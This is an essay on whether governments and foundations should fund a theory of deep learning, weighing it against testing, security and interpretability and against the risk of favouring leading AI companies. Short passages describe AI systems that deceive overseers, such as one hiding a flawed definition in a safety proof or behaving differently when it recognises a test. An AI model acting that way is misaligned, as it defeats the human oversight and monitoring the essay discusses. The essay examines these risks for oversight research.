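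The most important reply from supporters of this funding is that people who want to supervise AI systems need a theory they can understand, unless they are willing to let the systems supervise themselves. Suppose an AI system wrote a 400-page proof that its successor was safe. A computer could check the logic, but someone would still have to decide whether the definition of "safe" was right and whether the assumptions held for the successor. A deceptive system could put an error in a definition, where the proof checker would not find it.

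The volume of output makes this harder. A mathematician who needed two working days to understand each of OpenAI's 722 manuscripts would take about six years to read them all. When theory is automated, the main shortage may be of people who can tell which results matter and explain them to regulators and engineers. Human oversight is therefore a good reason to keep funding people who understand the theory, though not necessarily to have them do all the calculations. A programme with this aim would pay for checking, simplifying and teaching as well as for new results, which is close to what Rahimi asked for in 2017.

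### Other uses for the same money

Before giving more money to basic theory, a funder should compare what the next few million dollars would achieve elsewhere.

Behavioural testing produces useful results fastest. If a tester finds that a model helps with a serious crime, the developer can act on it this week without knowing how the model learned to do so. More tests also make it easier to estimate how often common failures occur. But very rare failures require an impractical number of tests, and testing does little about a model that behaves differently when it recognises a test.

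Security includes protecting a model's parameters from theft, restricting what an agent can reach on a network, and keeping records that let investigators reconstruct what happened. A well-designed restriction works whatever concepts the model has learned, so it is valuable on any timeline and under any theory. But developers have to relax restrictions to make a model useful. An agent that manages a company's computers needs access to them, and once it has that access, its safety depends partly on what it tries to do.

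Interpretability researchers face a similar choice. According to Simon and colleagues, the field has recently split into an *ambitious* camp, which hopes for a full explanatory theory, and a *pragmatic* camp, which is mostly interested in interventions for particular cases. Google DeepMind's interpretability team adopted the pragmatic approach in 2025. Its leader, Neel Nanda, already knew what full explanations can achieve, having led the study that reverse-engineered modular addition. A pragmatic researcher starts from a safety problem, finds a task on which progress is measurable, and tries simple methods before complicated ones.

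The evidence on monitoring favours this approach for problems that researchers can already measure. In the hallucination tests and the later steering experiments, a team that cared only about results could have got most of them with simple methods.

The approach is weaker when nobody has a trustworthy task for measuring progress. A team can compare two lie detectors on statements it knows to be false, but it can't test them on a form of deception that nobody has recognised yet, or show that success on the known statements will carry over to it. Theory might help identify when results carry over, but it has not yet done so for a frontier model.

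Theory looks like a poor choice for a funder who can make only one grant and wants to reduce risk in the next two years, because testing, security and pragmatic interpretability have clearer ways of helping in that time. A government or foundation with a large budget can reasonably spend a modest share on theory to prepare for cases in which the other methods fail, provided it is willing to stop. Its money may add less to those other methods than the quality of the work suggests, because companies already have commercial reasons to test and secure their products and employ their own interpretability teams. Independent testing is an exception, because a company's own staff can't provide it.

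### Results that would change the answer

Theorists have made this easier by stating what they hope to achieve. Simon and colleagues want their theory to be predictive and useful. Their goals include less hyperparameter tuning, tools for designing training data, and rigorous foundations for safety work. They also expect progress on ten specific problems within ten years. Science advances unevenly, but if nobody has solved any of the ten by the end of 2029, it would be reasonable to doubt the schedule.

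The most informative test would be to forecast how new fine-tuning datasets will change a model, which is the kind of forecast needed to anticipate emergent misalignment. A funder could run a contest in which theorists submit sealed predictions before an independent team trains the models. Experienced engineers should also submit predictions, as should people using a simple measure such as the distance between activations. If the theorists did clearly better than both groups, that would be strong evidence for funding them. If they did no better, their explanations of earlier results would deserve less credit. The contest would cost little by the standards of AI research.

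Scaling laws are another area where theorists can publish predictions that could prove wrong. A theory that could calculate the exponent for an unfamiliar collection of text before any models were trained on it would overcome a limitation of the best current formula. For monitoring, the equivalent would be a definition of "feature" that let engineers predict which combinations of inputs would cause false alarms in a real language model. The toy model of superposition already makes such predictions possible for five features in two dimensions.

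Adoption is a useful test because engineers have no reason to use theory that doesn't help them. If a developer delayed a training run, changed its data or rejected a safety case because of a theoretical result, that would be stronger evidence of theory's value than another survey of promising directions. The case for further funding would be weaker if, by the end of the decade, theorists were still mostly explaining what others had found by experiment, or if pragmatic teams had solved the same problems first with simpler tools.

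Progress in automated research could weaken or strengthen the case for funding theory. If AI systems began to produce theories of training that predicted correctly and that ordinary specialists could follow, funders should move money from producing theory to checking it. If the theories predicted well but nobody could follow them, we would need more people who can simplify and test them than we do now.

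## The objection that theory favours the leading companies

A theory of deep learning could succeed and still mainly benefit the few companies that train the largest models. Critics can give four separate reasons to expect this:

- Companies with the most computing power can use a published result first and gain most from it.
- Public money for theory then subsidises private products.
- Rules that demand theoretical assurance could cost more than smaller firms can afford.
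- Theory that makes training more efficient speeds up AI capabilities as well as control.

Fixing one of these problems can make another worse. For instance, publishing a result openly stops any single company from owning it, but also spreads faster training methods to everyone.

### Who gains from a better algorithm

*Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) distinguishes two effects of cheaper training. The *access effect* is that more developers can afford a model of a given quality. The *performance effect* is that every developer can train a better model on the same budget. Suppose a model with some new ability costs 200 million dollars to train, and three developers have budgets of 100 million, 10 million and 1 million. If a published result halves the cost, only the richest developer can afford the model. The second can't afford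 it until training is 20 times as efficient as it was originally, and by then the richest can train models that would originally have cost 2 billion dollars.

The leader's advantage shrinks if performance on the task has a ceiling. Classifiers have read handwritten digits with over 99 percent accuracy since the early 2000s, so more computing power now improves accuracy very little. But in direct competition, such as financial trading, even a small lead can be worth a lot.

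This example assumes that a better algorithm helps everyone by the same factor. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues found evidence in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) that the biggest improvements of the past decade did not help everyone equally. They trained small language models with older and newer methods and compared how much computing each needed to reach the same loss. Four newer components of the transformer improved efficiency by roughly the same factor at every size. But the transformer's advantage over the LSTM, an older type of network that reads text one token at a time, grew with scale. The transformer was 7.9 times as efficient at one level of loss and 29 times as efficient at a lower level, which took more computing to reach.

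They then extrapolated to 1.3 × 10²² arithmetic operations, a typical budget for a notable model in 2023. At that scale, they estimated that modern methods are 3,360 times as efficient as an LSTM. The transformer contributes a factor of 352, a better balance between parameters and data a factor of 3.7, and the other changes a factor of 2.6. At 10¹⁶ operations, the total gain may be only a factor of about 20.

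The difference between real competitors is probably smaller. A modern graphics processor can do 10¹⁶ operations in a few minutes, so no AI company trains its main models at that scale. If the gain rises steadily on a logarithmic scale between the two points, a run of 10²⁰ operations would have become about 570 times as efficient. The larger run would then have gained about six times as much from better methods, in addition to having 130 times the compute. These estimates are also extrapolated far beyond the experiments, in which the largest network had 29 million parameters.

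*Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) had concluded instead that changes in how steeply performance improves with scale contributed very little. It fitted formulas to the results of existing models, but methods improved as computing budgets grew over those years, so their effects are hard to separate. Controlled experiments, even small ones, are better suited to this question.

Of the changes Gundlach and colleagues examined, the better balance between parameters and data is closest to what researchers in learning mechanics hope to provide. It came from more accurate scaling laws and made little difference to small models. μP also helps most when a model is too expensive to tune directly. So some of the best-known results in this area do favour large developers.

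More recent progress may not have had the same bias. Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, analysed the scores of 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025 on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning. Computing power accounted for 80 to 90 percent of performance at the frontier. The compute used to train the top model grew nearly 5,000-fold, while the progress shared by all developers was equivalent to a 7.5-fold increase in compute. Their main calculation assumes that shared progress helps models of every size equally, an assumption Gundlach and colleagues reject. But Mertens and colleagues also tested whether the benefit of extra compute had changed over the period, and found no significant difference.

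Both studies could be right. The transformer dates from 2017 and the better balance from early 2022, so both advances came before the period that Mertens and colleagues studied. Those two advances favoured scale, but the next theoretical result may not. The studies are not fully independent, since Neil Thompson worked on both, and neither covers the reasoning models that have since become common.

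### What the leading companies already know

Publishing a result that the leading companies already know can narrow their advantage. The large laboratories invest heavily in their scaling teams because, as Simon told Imbue, the company that does this work better could have the better model after its next training run. Much of what they learn stays private. Pilz and colleagues note that OpenAI described the architecture, data and algorithms of GPT-2 in 2019 but revealed almost nothing comparable about GPT-4 in 2023. Other companies acquire such knowledge through leaks, independent discovery and employees who change jobs.

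Private knowledge seems to matter. Mertens and colleagues estimate that the most efficient developer got about 60 times as much out of its computing power as small developers did. Published theory could replace only part of this advantage, because the advantage also comes from better data and engineering. Even within one company, two models could differ in efficiency by a factor of more than 40. That suggests even the leaders don't fully understand what makes training efficient, so they would also gain from a good theory.

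### Public money and private profit

The economist Mariana Mazzucato argued in *The Entrepreneurial State* (2013) that taxpayers often carry the risk of early research while companies keep most of the profit. Her examples include the publicly funded technologies behind the iPhone. The same could happen with theories of deep learning. GPT-4 reportedly cost up to 100 million dollars to train. A publicly funded result that cut this cost by 5 percent would have saved OpenAI up to 5 million dollars, but would have saved a university group only 5,000 dollars on a 100,000-dollar training run.

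Companies also benefit from the people whom public money trains. Nur Ahmed, Muntasir Wahed and Neil Thompson reported in *Science* in 2023 that about 70 percent of new AI PhDs in North America went into industry in 2020, up from 21 percent in 2004. Industry's share of the largest models rose from 11 percent in 2010 to 96 percent in 2021. If the field's main shortage is of theorists, as Kosoy believes, a programme that trains more of them will also supply the leading companies with staff.

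The strength of this objection depends on the kind of research being funded. Pilz and colleagues expect most dangerous capabilities to appear first in models from the developers who spend most on compute. A publicly funded method for detecting deception would therefore protect people best if those developers adopted it quickly, even if it also improved their products. Public funding for research that makes training cheaper is harder to justify, because companies can expect to recover the cost of that research themselves, as Microsoft's support for μP suggests.

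### When assurance becomes a barrier to entry

In 1971 the economist George Stigler argued that established firms often seek regulation because it can keep competitors out. Even a well-meant rule can keep them out if compliance costs about the same for every firm. If a safety case requires specialists who cost $5 million a year, that is 0.05 percent of revenue for a company with annual revenue of $10 billion, but half of revenue for one with $10 million.

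The best evidence comes from the European Union's data protection rules, which took effect in 2018. Rebecca Janßen and colleagues estimated in 2022 that the rules led about a third of apps to leave Google's store and halved the number of new ones. Garrett Johnson and colleagues found that websites dropped smaller technology suppliers more often than large ones, which raised concentration in that market by 17 percent. Most of the overall increase had faded by the end of 2018. The data protection rules covered very small firms, so they may be a poor guide to AI rules that apply only to the largest developers.

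Legislators have tried to limit the burden by setting thresholds. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, and gives the model's developer extra duties. California's 2025 law on frontier AI puts its heaviest duties on developers with revenue above 500 million dollars a year. Pilz and colleagues support oversight of large users of compute because it can address the most severe risks, though it can do so only for a time.

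Better algorithms make compute thresholds out of date. After a 7.5-fold gain in efficiency, a model trained with about 1.3 × 10²⁴ operations would perform as well as one that previously needed 10²⁵. A regulator then has to leave capable models outside the rule or lower the threshold until it covers smaller companies. Theory might offer a better measure. Simon told Imbue that theory could let people describe and regulate AI systems in terms other than raw statistics such as training tokens and operations. If regulators could measure what makes a model dangerous, they could cover dangerous models and exempt harmless ones, regardless of size.

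Theory could also reduce the cost of compliance. If researchers publish a proof that a monitor works under certain conditions, every developer can use the proof and only has to show that the conditions hold. But if showing this requires training dozens of large models, only rich companies will be able to afford it. A requirement for theoretical assurance is therefore most likely to protect the leading companies if it comes before researchers have found affordable ways to meet it.

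### Faster capabilities

Dan Hendrycks and Mantas Mazeika warned in *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research* (2022) that safety research can also speed up general capabilities, and urged researchers to improve safety relative to capabilities. Faster progress is part of the aim of learning mechanics. Simon and colleagues list faster convergence and better performance from the same compute and data among its practical goals. Kunin told Imbue that predicting scaling exponents in advance would be a huge win for developing more powerful systems.

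The size of the speed-up is very uncertain. Josh Albrecht, Imbue's chief technology officer, said that theory might make training only 10 percent more efficient, or might show that engineers have been doing it "totally wrong". Training efficiency has improved by an estimated factor of 2.1 to 2.8 per year. At those rates, a 10 percent gain equals 1 to 1.5 months of ordinary progress, and a tenfold gain equals two to three years.

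AI systems that help with research could amplify the gain. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, model a loop in which better algorithms produce more capable models, which then help to find still better algorithms. Progress keeps accelerating without any additional people or computing power if

(direct effect of past progress on new progress) + (effect through more capable models) > 1.

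Both terms are *elasticities*, meaning they give the percentage change in the rate of progress for a 1 percent improvement in algorithms. The direct effect is usually well below 1, because the easiest ideas tend to come first. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that the total would exceed 1 if each additional point on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a combined measure of AI performance, raised research productivity by at least 15 percent. They roughly estimate the actual figure at 9 percent, though it seems to be rising. On these numbers, a theoretical advance would not set off self-sustaining acceleration, but the companies with the best models could still build on it fastest.

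A funder has to weigh how much a result would help control AI against how much it would advance capabilities. This is easier for an optimiser that needs less compute, which does little for control, or a proof that a monitor fails, which does little for capabilities. It is harder when a result would help with both. If a theory could predict which traits a dataset would teach, developers could use it to keep deception out of a model or to make the model better at programming.

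### Could open theory limit monopoly?

Unlike the critics, Imbue says that a better theory will make AI systems "easier to build openly, and harder to monopolize". Its chief executive, Kanjun Qiu, calls theory a tool for democratising power. Imbue would itself benefit if the leading laboratories lost their advantage, because it is much smaller than they are and makes open tools for AI agents. It also employs Simon as a research fellow.

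The low cost of the research supports Imbue's claim. Simon and colleagues say that experiments in deep learning are fairly cheap and quick, and that newcomers mainly need undergraduate mathematics and some familiarity with the field. Karkada and colleagues, for example, needed only a consumer graphics card to calculate their word vectors. Outsiders can therefore make discoveries, but they may not be able to exploit them. Gundlach and colleagues point out that some improvements look modest in small experiments and become important only at large scale. A university could discover such an improvement without recognising its value, and a large company could then test it on a bigger model.

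Open models help outsiders too, and they made the steering experiments possible. But academics depend on large developers to keep releasing them. If the developers stopped, academics would soon be testing their theories on outdated systems.

Edwards and Emberson of Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI, estimated in May 2026 that open models trail closed ones by about four months. A short lag makes it hard for one company to keep a capability to itself. But the estimate covers every way capabilities spread, including larger budgets, copied techniques and hired staff, so it doesn't show that theory had any effect. The best open models also often come from large companies.

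Imbue's claim is more convincing for models behind the frontier. Mertens and colleagues found that, among major developers, the compute needed to reach a modest score on MMLU-Pro fell by a factor of 50 over the period they studied, and that company-specific techniques contributed about as much as shared progress. If theorists worked out and published some of those techniques, more firms could build useful small models. But firms would still need enormous amounts of compute to build frontier models.

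### Funding terms that change who gains

Funders could start by requiring grant holders to publish their results, code and data. This would prevent a company from claiming exclusive rights to publicly funded work. It would do less about unequal computing power, so funders could also ask researchers to report the size of an improvement at several scales. This need not be expensive, since the growing advantage of transformers over LSTMs was already visible in networks with fewer than 30 million parameters.

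Shared public computing would let academics follow up results that looked promising at small scale. It would need to be large enough to show whether a trend continues, but not as large as a leading company's data centre. Without it, researchers have to ask a company to run the larger test, and the company learns the answer first.

The choice of research questions may matter as much as computing power. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that past algorithms may favour large scale because researchers had no reason to look for ones that didn't. Computing budgets kept growing, so the most valuable methods were those that used large budgets well. A funder could reward methods that do more with a small, fixed budget. Such a programme could reduce the bias towards scale if these incentives caused it. If the bias instead comes from the nature of learning itself, the programme will find little, but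 that result would still be useful.

Theorists who study frontier models need access to more than the models' answers. Some companies let customers fine-tune a model through an online service, but research on steering and monitoring also requires the model's activations, and a theory of training requires copies of the model saved during training. Pilz and colleagues discuss structured access, in which outsiders can examine a model while the developer keeps control of its parameters. This is safer than releasing the parameters, because a release can't be undone. When a company joins a public research programme, the funder could require it to provide such access and to let researchers publish unfavourable findings without its approval.

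Governments could write assurance rules that put the strictest duties on the most dangerous systems, and pay for tests and proofs that any developer can use. Exempting companies based only on their size would be risky, because a small firm can now train a model that only a large one could have trained a few years ago. Subsidising the small firm's safety case would protect competition while still requiring the firm to do the work.

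None of these terms prevents theory from speeding up capabilities, and open publication can make this worse. A funder could refuse to support work whose main benefit is cheaper training, or delay publication of a result that would greatly speed up progress. Delay works only if others are unlikely to find the result soon. If a large company already has it, secrecy would keep it from smaller competitors and independent safety researchers without slowing that company.
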